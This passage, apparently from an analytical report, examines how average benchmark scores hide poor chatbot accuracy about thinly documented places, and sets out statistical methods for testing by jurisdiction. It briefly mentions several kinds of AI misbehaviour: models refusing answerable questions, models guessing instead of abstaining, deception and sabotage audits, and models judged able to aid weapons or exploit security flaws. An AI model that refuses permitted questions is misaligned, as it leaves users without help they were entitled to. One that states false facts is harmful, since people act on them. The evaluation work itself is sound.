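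Every model scored lowest on questions about Africa and Asia, but these questions barely affect the overall score. Adding up the country counts gives 285 questions about Africa (3.2% of the test) and 653 about Asia (7.2%). If a model's score on the African questions fell from 30% to zero, its overall score would drop by less than one point. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two best models when tested without extra reasoning, were 1.5 points apart, at 36.5% and 35.0%, so a model could get every question about Africa wrong and keep its place in the ranking.

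The score for Africa is itself an average, and its questions are spread very unevenly across countries. South Africa and Egypt account for 240 of the 285 questions, while Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has three. None are about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Almeida and colleagues found one of the largest gaps in their test of news events. Models probably know South Africa and Egypt better than most of the continent, so ListQA's score for Africa is probably higher than the true average.

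For most models, South America had the highest score of any region outside the United States, which doesn't fit the idea that models do worst everywhere outside rich countries. But the score comes from just 180 questions, 120 of them about Brazil, so chance could easily shift it by several points. The questions also vary in difficulty. Annotators looked for Wikipedia tables on popular subjects, and a popular South American subject may be a football tournament or film award that people write about worldwide.

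Giving every continent equal weight would keep the 7,049 American questions from dominating the overall score. But the 180 South American questions would then count for as much as the American ones, so a few lucky or unlucky answers to them would visibly change the score. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge the American majority as a limitation and suggest a more balanced set of questions in future.

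An average can also conceal unreliability unrelated to geography. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, these five succeeded only 85.8% of the time on average. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better, so their errors must have clustered in certain questions. Most errors across all 18 models were in visual perception. Errors about places probably cluster similarly, with a model nearly always right about some jurisdictions and nearly always wrong about others.

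### What developers report

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and how the company tested its safety. In September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra. Neither company breaks down its main results on factual accuracy by the country or jurisdiction a question is about.

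Anthropic measured factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering 41 topics. The main result is a net score that counts a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, which a model could reach by answering 57% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering 78.5% correctly and 21.5% wrongly. Anthropic therefore also reports the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It notes that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

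Abstention matters especially for thinly documented places. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience's combined index of recall and hallucination. It ranked only 15th on how often it abstained, rather than answering wrongly, on questions it didn't get right.

A model that often guesses when it lacks a fact can still score well overall if it has stored many facts, but its guesses will produce the most false answers about the regions where it has stored the fewest. Suppose a model answers wrongly 60% of the time when it lacks a fact. If it has stored 80% of the facts people ask about one region and 20% of those they ask about another, it will give false answers to 12% of questions about the first region and 48% of questions about the second.

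Anthropic also warns that the quality of the model's output varies by language. On GMMLU, which extends a standard knowledge test to 42 languages, Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%. Like an average over places, this average can conceal a weak result. If the model scored 95% in 41 of the languages, it could have scored 53% in the last one. Even a score for each language would not show how accurate the model is about different countries, because a physics question is the same in Yorùbá as in English. A second test, MILU, is more relevant because it covers culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, but Anthropic again reports only an average, 93.0%.

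OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported an error. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the reported one. It found that Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it deliberately chose conversations with reported errors.

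Testing a model on conversations in which users reported errors is a sensible way to check whether known mistakes have gone away. But it probably misses many errors about thinly documented places, because users can only report errors they notice. A Californian who is wrongly told that a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit can find the right figure in seconds. A tenant in Thimphu who is given a made-up deadline may never find out, so that conversation is unlikely to be included in the test.

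Fortune (2026) quoted Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complaining that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" for OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error for the whole test, let alone for one country.

*Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025, gives error rates weighted by actual use, based on a sample of real ChatGPT use with web search. It shows a major false claim in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. That was a large improvement for the average user. But a country that accounts for 4.8% or less of ChatGPT's use could have a major false claim in every response without contradicting the chart. At most 20 countries can have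 a larger share, and the real number is surely much smaller.

Health results are also reported as overall scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and 64.7 on a version for clinicians, after adjusting for the length of the answers. A hospital in Ghana could use these scores to compare Astra with an older model, but not to find out whether Astra gives the right advice about the medicines and vaccinations available in Ghana.

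Both companies may well have more detailed results they haven't published. OpenAI could sort its ChatGPT conversations by the place they concern without identifying any user. Sorting the results of a test organised by topic in the same way would first require labelling each question with a place, and many questions about medicine or software don't have one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses geography mainly for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that take account of the system's intended geographical setting, as far as its purpose requires. Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

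Two other provisions come close to requiring disaggregated evaluation, meaning separate results for each group. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for the specific groups of people the provider intends it to be used on. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the accuracy for those groups as well as the expected overall accuracy, which implies that an overall figure alone can be inadequate.

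These rules work best for a system that will be used in a known place. The high-risk list includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. If a company sells such a tool to the Portuguese government, its test data have to reflect conditions in Portugal, and the accuracy it declares should be meaningful there. That overall figure could still conceal lower accuracy in one region of Portugal, such as the Azores, unless the company reports that region separately.

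A general-purpose chatbot that answers a tenant's question falls largely outside the high-risk rules. The list of high-risk purposes includes helping a judge research the law, but not giving the public informal answers about deposits. Even for high-risk systems, it is unclear whether people who ask about one country's law count as a "group of persons". The Act's wording fits groups defined by age, sex or disability more naturally than groups defined by the place they ask about.

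The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, companies decide whether to publish accuracy by place.

### Which safety claims depend on local facts

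If changing the place in a typical question changes the right answer, an overall score is weak support for a claim about the model, and the claim needs results broken down by place.

An overall score is clearly not enough to support a safety claim about legal advice, or about voting, even within one country. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, chatbots gave outdated or wrong answers four times as often about Ohio as about Georgia. A company that quoted the average error rate for all ten states would overstate the risk to voters in Georgia and understate it in Ohio.

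Advice about benefits depends just as much on place, because eligibility rules, payment amounts and appeal deadlines can differ between neighbouring states. The 50-state averages that Afane and colleagues reported for unemployment insurance can't support a claim that a tool is safe for claimants in Wyoming.

Some health advice applies everywhere, and some depends on the country. The body responds to a fever in much the same way everywhere, so an overall score is a reasonable guide to how well a model explains it. But countries differ in which medicines pharmacies sell without a prescription, which vaccinations children receive and where to get care at night. A model could give a parent in Malawi excellent medical explanations and then recommend a service that doesn't exist there.

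Some safety features also rely on local facts. When a user seems to be in danger, a model may suggest calling a crisis line or the emergency services. If it gives someone in Nepal a correct American number, a test that checks only whether the response was supportive would count it as a success. Age rules raise a similar problem. OpenAI tests whether Astra applies its policies on age-restricted goods to users under 18. But the legal age for buying alcohol or driving differs between countries, so a response can comply with the company's policy and still misstate local law.

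Claims about dangerous capabilities depend little on how well a model knows particular places. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI judges that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Chemistry and software work the same way everywhere, so both judgements would stand even if the models knew nothing about Bhutan, for example. A model that knows little about a particular town might be slightly less useful for attacking its water supply, but developers should not rely on that.

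Developers also measure dangerous behaviour in a way that is less likely to hide failures in an average. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker tries repeatedly to get harmful help, and Astra passes only if it withholds that help every time. If it fails once in a hundred attempts, it fails the test, whereas an ordinary average would give it 99%. An equally strict test of factual accuracy would report the error rate for the worst region as well as the average.

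Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of Claude's general conduct gives too little weight to problems that appear more readily in other languages. An overall score can hide weak regions in the same way, but the audit's problem concerns language, and there is little reason to expect a model to become more deceptive because a question is about a particular country, such as Bhutan.

### Usage weighting and expected harm

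The best argument for an overall score is that it can measure total harm if its weights reflect actual use. If a million people ask about California and a hundred ask about Bhutan, a developer would prevent more harm by reducing the error rate for California by one percentage point than by eliminating every error about Bhutan.

The argument is correct if every error does the same amount of harm. In general,

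expected harm = n₁p₁h₁ + n₂p₂h₂ + …

where n is the number of questions about a place, p is the error rate and h is the average harm from an error. If h is the same everywhere, expected harm is simply the total number of questions, times the usage-weighted error rate, times h. If h varies, the usage-weighted error rate is no longer enough.

One reason for h to vary is that some people can check an answer more easily than others. The following figures are invented.

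| | Well-documented places | Thinly documented places |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 995,000 | 5,000 |
| Error rate | 3% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 29,850 | 3,000 |
| Share of wrong answers that users act on | 5% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that users act on | 1,493 | 1,500 |

Half of the harm comes from the 0.5% of questions about thinly documented places, even though the overall error rate of 3.3% looks good. Someone who asks about one of these places has a 30% chance of acting on a wrong answer, which is 200 times the 0.15% chance for everyone else.

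The result depends heavily on the assumption that people in thinly documented places are ten times as likely to act on an error. If that likelihood were 5% everywhere, these places would account for about 9% of the harm. That is still far more than their share of the questions, but a developer could reasonably decide to work on the other 91% first.

We have little direct evidence about how much people's reliance on models varies. Alrajeh argues that models are least reliable for the users and jurisdictions with the fewest alternatives, but the study tested models, not their users. The claim seems plausible, since a lack of web pages on a subject limits both what a model can learn and what its users can check its answers against. But some people without a good website can still get help in other ways. A tenant in a small country, for example, may find it easier to phone the right official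 than a tenant in Los Angeles would.

Usage weighting has other problems that don't depend on reliance. People stop asking a chatbot about subjects it has answered badly, and those who hear that it is bad on their country's law may never start. As they leave, their country's weight falls and the overall score improves, even though the model hasn't changed. The weights can also shift abruptly. Questions about voting in Ohio will jump shortly before an election there, so an average based on spring use would be out of date when voters need accurate answers.

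Errors about one place also tend to be the same error, and a count of wrong answers does not distinguish one error repeated 30,000 times from 30,000 unrelated errors. Unrelated errors each harm one person, and other people will often notice and correct them. But if a chatbot gives every voter in one county the same wrong deadline, it could keep enough of them from voting to change the result of a close local race. The old signature deadline that most chatbots gave for Arizona is an error of this kind.

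Giving each place equal weight isn't a good general solution either. An error about Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count over 100,000 times as much per resident as an error about India. The overall score would also depend on what counts as a place. The United States is one entry in a list of about 200 countries, but it has at least 50 entries in a list of jurisdictions that make their own tenancy law, while Bhutan still has one.

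The right way to weight regions in an overall score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A company that wants to estimate how many false answers its chatbot gives in a year should weight each region by usage. A company that claims its chatbot is safe to consult about the law wherever its users live needs a separate figure for each jurisdiction, because no average can support that claim.

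### Safety or product quality

Another objection is that uneven reliability is a problem of product quality and has little to do with safety. A map that omits a remote district's back roads is less useful, but few people would call it unsafe. On this view, competition will fix the worst gaps, and safety researchers should concentrate on risks that could kill large numbers of people. Extending "safety" to cover deposit rules could also distract companies and regulators from those risks.

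The comparison of scale is fair. A tenant who loses a deposit suffers real harm, but not on the scale of an epidemic. The evidence on regional differences in reliability doesn't suggest that companies should spend less on testing for dangerous capabilities.

Competition gives companies little reason to fix errors about thinly documented places. It rewards them for fixing faults that many customers notice and care about, but these errors affect few customers, who often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Losing every user in a market as small as Bhutan might not noticeably affect a company's revenue.

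Developers also treat factual accuracy as a safety matter. Anthropic reports hallucinations alongside deception and sabotage, in the chapter of its system card that assesses whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. OpenAI's system card for Astra has chapters on health and hallucinations between those on attacks and alignment. If a company cites a low overall error rate as evidence that its model is safe, it can't fairly dismiss a high error rate for some of its users as a question of quality.

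For most questions about places, a wrong answer is a problem of quality rather than safety. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for the opening of a provincial museum, hardly anybody is worse off. An error becomes a safety problem when people are likely to act on the answer and can't easily undo the result, such as a missed appeal deadline, a vote that doesn't count or an unsafe combination of medicines. The number of people affected matters for deciding what to fix first, but a mistake does the same harm to a person who relies on it however few others are affected.

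Making a model equally accurate everywhere may not be possible soon, but a developer can limit its claims to the places it has tested. If a company has tested legal answers only for the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, it can state that in the system card and have the chatbot warn people who ask about anywhere else. The tenants' advice service in Sydney would then know that the company had not tested answers about New South Wales law, and could run its own tests before relying on the chatbot.

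## How to design tests that reveal weak regions

Comparing a chatbot's reliability across places requires questions that are about equally hard everywhere. If the tenants' advice service in Sydney wrote 30 questions about New South Wales law and counted the chatbot's wrong answers, it wouldn't learn whether the chatbot does worse on New South Wales than on California. Even for New South Wales alone, 30 questions reveal less than most people expect. Researchers have tried several ways to get questions of similar difficulty.

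### One template for every country

The easiest method is to write one question, such as "What is the unemployment rate in this country?", and take the answers from an official table. Moayeri and colleagues built their 2,225 World Bank questions this way. The wording, definition and source stay the same for every country. The World Bank also defines the regions and income groups, so the testers can't draw the boundaries to suit their conclusion.

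A template doesn't make a question equally hard everywhere, as the electricity figures for rich countries showed. The answers aren't perfectly comparable either. Many countries lack data for some years, so Moayeri and colleagues averaged the figures available from the past three years. The answer for a country that publishes late therefore rests on older data. The choice of year can affect the measured error. Of the 20 models, 13 had their lowest error against 2021 figures, and one model's error rose from 0.50 to 0.54 when the answer key used 2022 figures instead.

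The bigger limitation is that official tables contain few of the facts people ask about. A model could give Bhutan's unemployment rate correctly but be unable to answer any questions about its tenancy law.

### The same problem under different laws

A test that covered every section of both California's Civil Code and an English housing act would compare laws of different lengths on different subjects. Comparative lawyers avoid this mismatch with functionalism, which starts from a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. Curran and colleagues applied functionalism to Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

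They graded the law each model cited rather than its advice, so they also checked that each answer addressed the problem and that the cited law supported the answer. Of the 900 responses, 22 failed at least one of these checks.

A functionalist test poses the same problem everywhere, but the problem may arise more often in some places than in others, so problems from an American forum may favour Los Angeles. Collecting problems in several countries would reduce this bias. The design is also expensive, because someone qualified in each legal system has to find the right answer.

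Alrajeh instead matched two data protection laws, one from the EU and one from Saudi Arabia, and asked about each in English and Arabic to separate the effect of the law from that of the language. The questions for each law ranged from famous articles to rarely cited ones. But the laws also differ in age, length and numbering, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which difference matters. Close pairs are hard to find outside fields such as data protection, where countries have often borrowed from each other's laws.

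### Provisions that don't exist

Questions about missing or repealed provisions show whether a model invents law. They are easy to mark, because any description of what a repealed article now requires must be wrong. The test also needs matching questions that have answers, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones.

In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 46,060 questions about distances, boundaries and other spatial facts. Of these, 3,589 had false premises, as a question would if it asked for the nearest hospital in a district that has none. Without retrieval, the models refused answerable questions more often than they rejected false premises in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, so their refusals showed caution but little ability to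 detect a false premise. When four of the models could look up facts in a database, they rejected 62% to 84% of the false premises and refused only 11% to 27% of the answerable questions.

Amended laws allow an even closer match. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes how to build such questions from German statutes. A program picks a paragraph that changed after the model's training ended and compares the new version with the old one. If the change affects something substantive, such as a deadline or an amount, a language model writes a case set after the change. A tester could also set the same case before the change, so that only the date differs. This works only where somebody has kept the old versions, which is less likely in thinly documented places.

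### Questions that name no place

All the designs above name the place or law, so they can't reveal which country a model assumes. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this with questions that name neither. Their results depend on which countries the answer key includes. For English, the key covers Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not India or Nigeria. A model that gave the Nigerian emergency number would get no credit unless another country on the list had the same number.

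Questions without a place can't measure knowledge on their own, so each one needs a second version that names the place.

### Questions written by local people

Researchers in one country may not think of the questions that matter in another. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) had people from 16 countries and regions propose questions about everyday life, such as what snacks preschool children eat. The researchers removed questions that made sense in only one place and kept 500. Five people from each place then answered every question, and a model's answer about a place counted as correct if any of the five people from that place had given it.

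This design covers knowledge that people rarely write down and allows comparisons between places that share a language. For example, GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when asked in Korean. But the researchers had trouble finding North Koreans to write the answers, so part of that gap may come from problems with the answer key.

The answers are also less certain in some places than in others. On average, about two in five people didn't give the most common answer to a question. Annotators in Northern Nigeria replied "I don't know" 1.9 times per question, compared with 0.4 times in South Korea. The researchers replaced these replies where they could, and ignored questions that three or more people couldn't answer. A vote among five people may be the best answer key available for everyday customs, but it would be a poor one for a legal deadline.

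Local exams provide a more authoritative answer key. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams, including driving tests and medical licensing exams. About 19% of the questions concern local law, regulations or procedures. But the exams differ in difficulty, so if a model scores lower for Greece than for Italy, that might only mean the Greek exams are harder.

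Comparing two exams from the same place helps separate weak regional knowledge from weak command of the language. GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. Because both exams in each comparison are in the same language, weak command of that language is unlikely to explain the gap.

INCLUDE also shows how a technical setting can make a model look weaker in a region than it is. When Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's output limit from 50 tokens to 512, its accuracy rose by 3 points on average, but by 17 points in Uzbek and 13 in Armenian. In those languages, it had often explained the context first and reached the shorter limit before giving an answer.

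### Balancing the sample

Test designers can also deliberately spread questions across different kinds of places. Böckling and colleagues divided the world into 12 categories by national income and population density, then sampled places from each, covering 201 countries and territories. Low-income countries account for 18% of their questions, whereas all of Africa accounts for 3% of Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's set of list questions. The sampling balances only the categories, so a single country can still have few questions. Low-income, sparsely populated areas have just 502 questions, spread over many countries and 65 question templates.

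A test with the same number of questions for each region can still hide a weak region if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers 30% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones correctly for a rich region, and 20% and 80% for a poor region. If 80% of the rich region's questions are hard but only 20% of the poor region's are, the overall scores are 42% and 68%, and the poor region looks better. Weighting hard and easy questions equally gives the rich region 60% and the poor region 50%. Böckling and colleagues had to make this kind of adjustment because their high-income questions included more of the hardest types.

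After the adjustment, eight of the nine models were up to 5.8 points more accurate about high-income countries when they answered from memory. These gaps mean little, because a test that is too hard for a model can't show where the model is weak. Every model scored below the 28.8% it could have got by always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

When given the relevant facts, all nine models did better on questions about high-income countries than on those about low-income countries, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. The supplied material was typically 1.4 times as long for the high-income questions, so it may have given the models more information.

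### How many questions each place needs

If a model answers all n questions about a place correctly, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with that result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model answers all 30 test questions about a region correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate there is still 9.5%. A model that is wrong 10% of the time would get 30 in a row right about once in 24 attempts. Many tests have far fewer relevant questions. The legal test set in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) has 317 questions, but only three depend on the jurisdiction or the date. If a model gets all three right, the upper bound on its error rate for such questions is 63%.

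Telling two places apart takes many more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per place, where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. For 10% and 15% the formula gives 683, and a slightly more exact version gives 685.

| True error rates | Questions per place |
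|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | about 685 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |

Repeating questions doesn't help much. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, asking ten times provides no more information than asking once.

Using the same problems in both places can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the model fails 8% of problems in both places, another 2% only in the first, and another 7% only in the second. The error rates are still 10% and 15%, but the tester needs only about 280 problems, because the problems the model fails in both places cancel out in the comparison.

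### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a model has the same true error rate, 20%, in each of 50 places, and a tester asks 100 questions about each. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 points. Across 50 places, chance alone will typically separate the highest and lowest results by about 4.5 standard errors, or 18 points. The best place might show 11% and the worst 29%, and a newspaper could easily report that the model is nearly three times as unreliable in the worst place as in the best. Even with 400 questions per place, chance would still produce a gap of about 9 points.

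A tester can measure the chance gap by shuffling the results. For each question, a program reassigns the 50 right or wrong marks to the places at random, then recalculates the gap between the best and worst places. It repeats the whole process a thousand times. If only five of the thousand shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Moayeri and colleagues used ten random groupings of countries, which is enough to estimate the average chance gap but not to show how rare a very large one would be.

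If a tester compares 50 places with the overall average at the 5% level, two or three will look unusual by chance even if the model is equally accurate on all of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each place to 0.1%. In the example above, a place would then need to be about 13 points from the average, instead of 8, to count as different.

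This makes false alarms rare, but it also misses many places that really are worse. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/50. It then flags the place with that p-value, and every place ranked before it, as different. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged places should be false alarms. This is usually the better choice for a first search for weak regions, since the tester can clear wrongly flagged places by asking more questions.

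### Borrowing information from similar places

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they estimate unemployment in a district where a national survey interviewed only 20 people. Their solution, small-area estimation, combines the district's own result with results from similar districts. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In its simplest form,

estimate = k × place's own rate + (1 − k) × group's average rate

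where k = τ²/(τ² + s²). Here s is the standard error of the place's own rate, and τ measures how much the true rates vary within the group. The observed rates vary for both reasons, so a tester can find τ by subtraction. If they have a standard deviation of 7 points and chance accounts for 4, τ is √(49 − 16), or 5.7 points.

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong for one small jurisdiction and an average of 20% wrong across similar ones. If the 40% comes from 30 questions, k, the weight given to the jurisdiction's own error rate, is 0.38 and the estimated error rate is 28%. If it comes from 300 questions, k is 0.86 and the estimate is 37%.

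Pooling gives better estimates on average, but it can hide the weak regions a tester is looking for. If the small jurisdiction's true error rate is 40%, the pooled estimate of 28% makes it look much safer than it is, so a report should give the raw result next to the pooled one. The estimate also depends on which jurisdictions are grouped together. Bhutan probably belongs with other thinly documented legal systems, not with India just because they share a border.

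Pooled estimates also help testers decide where to ask more questions. Places with error rates near 0% or 100% need fewer questions than those in between. For a margin of error of 8 points, a tester needs roughly 30 questions if the error rate is 5%, but 150 if it is 50%. If the aim is to find places with error rates above a certain limit, the extra questions should go to places whose results are too close to the limit to show which side they are on. If a place looked bad in the first round, chance probably raised its error rate a little, so its final error rate should come from the new questions alone.

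### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key can make a model look weak on a region. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions incorrectly for each of two regions, but the key is wrong for 2% of the questions about one region and 12% of those about the other. If correct answers are always marked wrong when the key is wrong, the measured error rates will be about 7% and 16%.

Errors in a test's reference answers are probably more common for thinly documented places. Böckling and colleagues calculated their answers from map databases and acknowledge that some answers are wrong because places are missing. If a clinic isn't on the map, a model that correctly names it as the nearest one gets no credit. Even governments' own comparisons of their laws contain omissions, as the US unemployment insurance tables showed.

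Other answer keys were correct when written but are now outdated. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, audits 53 legal test sets for whether they give dates, the version of the law and a saved copy of the text. JEC-QA, a Chinese set from 2020, has none of these, so a tester can't easily tell which of its answers are outdated. Such answers would lower the score of a model with current knowledge and raise that of an older model.

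Testers should recheck a random sample of the answer key for every place. If they recheck only the questions the model got wrong, they will find errors in the key that lowered its score but miss those that raised it. When no official text is available for a question, they should leave it out and report how many they left out for each place. Without that count, a jurisdiction with ten easy-to-check rules could look better documented than it is.

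### When the judge lacks the same knowledge

Marking thousands of written answers by hand is expensive, so testers often use a language model as a judge. If the judge and the chatbot being tested both lack information about Bhutanese law, the judge may accept a plausible 21-day deadline that the chatbot made up.

Giving the judge the official answer helps a lot. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge with the official answer agreed with human markers 88.3% of the time. It accepted about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, often because they were less specific than the official answer. In *LegalScope* (2026), a test of Chinese law, a judge agreed closely with lawyers on exam questions but poorly on real cases, where the correlation for single answers was 0.31. Averaging the marks for each model raised the correlation to 0.70. A judge may therefore rank models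 fairly well without being able to identify which answers are wrong.

Even when it has the official answer, a model judge can be too generous. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that a human examiner marked down for reaching the wrong conclusion about who was liable. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted the conclusion and gave the answer a higher mark than any of the human examiners. Human markers also disagree with each other. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German law, the highest and lowest human marks for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average, while the model judge was 10.8 points from the human average.

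The best comparison of how model judges perform across countries concerns culture rather than law. *JuICE* (2026) tested how well models find cultural and linguistic errors in answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. It scored the models with F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. When all the answers were in English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.48 and 0.52 for the other three countries but only 0.30 for the United States, where one might expect it to do best.

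This doesn't mean that judges know Bangladesh better than the United States. The researchers warn that the errors differed in kind and difficulty, and that those in the American answers were more often subtle. Models also helped write the answer key. In the English answers about Bangladesh, human annotators first marked about one error per answer and Gemini 3 Pro marked five, which people then confirmed or rejected. For the United States, people marked more errors than Gemini did. Newer Gemini models would naturally do better against a key that an older Gemini model helped write.

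Letting a judge look things up can introduce another regional bias. In another JuICE experiment, a program extracted 15,134 cultural claims from the answers. Wikipedia articles failed to support 11,052 of them, while Google Search failed to support only 2,958. A judge that treats missing evidence as an error will mark down true statements about places that its source covers poorly.

Language is another source of error. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that researchers tend to trust LLM judges too much and usually rely on only one. No published study seems to measure how often LLM judges err on the same legal questions across many jurisdictions, so testers have to check this themselves.

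If people mark a sample of the answers, a tester can correct for the judge's mistakes:

true accuracy = (share the judge accepts − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose t is 85% everywhere, but f is 3% for California and 30% for Bhutan. If the chatbot's true accuracy is 90% for California and 50% for Bhutan, the judge will accept 77% and 58% of its answers, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 19. Correcting the Bhutanese result with California's rates gives 66%, well above the true 50%. The human markers therefore need to check answers from each group of similar places. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more general version of this correction, which also allows for judges that are better on some parts of a test than on others.

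### What a report should contain

Two earlier papers established the idea of reporting results by group. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, reporting its performance separately for relevant groups and conditions. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examined the choices involved in producing such results, including which groups to compare and who should do the testing.

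For places, the core of a report could be a table like this one, which shows invented results for 100 questions per jurisdiction.

| Jurisdiction | Search | Correct | Wrong (95% interval) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Off | 88% | 9% (5–16%) | 3% |
| California | On | 93% | 5% (2–11%) | 2% |
| Bhutan | Off | 20% | 55% (45–64%) | 25% |
| Bhutan | On | 62% | 14% (9–22%) | 24% |

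Test results need a separate column for abstentions because models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. When Böckling and colleagues tested models without retrieval, Qwen3.5-35B got 17.3% of all questions right and Gemma 3 got 16.7%. But Qwen answered only 30% of the questions, while Gemma answered 97% and got about 80% of all questions wrong.

Reporting results in separate rows for search on and search off shows whether a weak result comes from closed-book recall or remains after the model has looked for documents. The report should also state the test date, the source of the answer key and how often people disagreed with the judge.

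The worst-group error, the error rate in the place where the model does worst, belongs at the top of the report, but only after a second measurement. In the example of 50 places that all had a true error rate of 20%, the worst one appeared to have a rate of 29%. Asking new questions about the worst few places removes most of this exaggeration.

### A plan for 50 jurisdictions

Suppose a company wants to offer a legal-information chatbot in 50 jurisdictions and has $250,000 to test it. It will not launch in any jurisdiction where more than 15% of the chatbot's answers are wrong with search on. The prices are assumptions, and local lawyers' fees would vary widely.

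| Item | Number | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys, round one | 3,000 | $40 | $120,000 |
| Answer keys, round two | 2,000 | $40 | $80,000 |
| Second lawyer rechecks keys | 500 | $40 | $20,000 |
| Lawyers mark a sample of answers | 2,500 | $10 | $25,000 |
| Running the chatbot and the judge | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |

The company first sorts the jurisdictions into five groups of ten by how well documented they are, perhaps using the number of web pages that mention their main statutes. It then prepares 60 questions for each jurisdiction. Forty are practical problems that it collects from people in all five groups and uses for every jurisdiction. Ten are about rules that have recently changed, and ten are about provisions that don't exist. Local lawyers write the answers from official texts and record the date and version.

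The company should choose its test questions before it sees any answers. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026), a good example, drew 200 questions at random from a larger set, within each jurisdiction and question type, before looking at either system's answers or scores. But jurisdictions with more questions in the larger set also got more in the sample, and a search for weak regions should start with the same number for every jurisdiction.

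In round one, the chatbot answers all 3,000 questions with search on and again with search off. With search on, a jurisdiction with 3 or fewer wrong answers out of 60 probably has an error rate below the 15% limit, and one with 15 or more is probably above it. Results from 4 to 14 are inconclusive. The company also requires the chatbot to answer a minimum share of the answerable questions, such as 70%, so that it can't pass by refusing.

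The chatbot also answers the 40 practical problems with no place named. This shows whether it asks where the problem arose, states an assumption, or picks a country without saying so. No new answer keys are needed, because the lawyers have already written answers for all 50 jurisdictions.

Round two has 2,000 new questions. The five jurisdictions with the highest error rates get 100 each, which gives a fair estimate of the worst-group error. The undecided jurisdictions split the other 1,500 evenly, so if there are 25, each gets 60.

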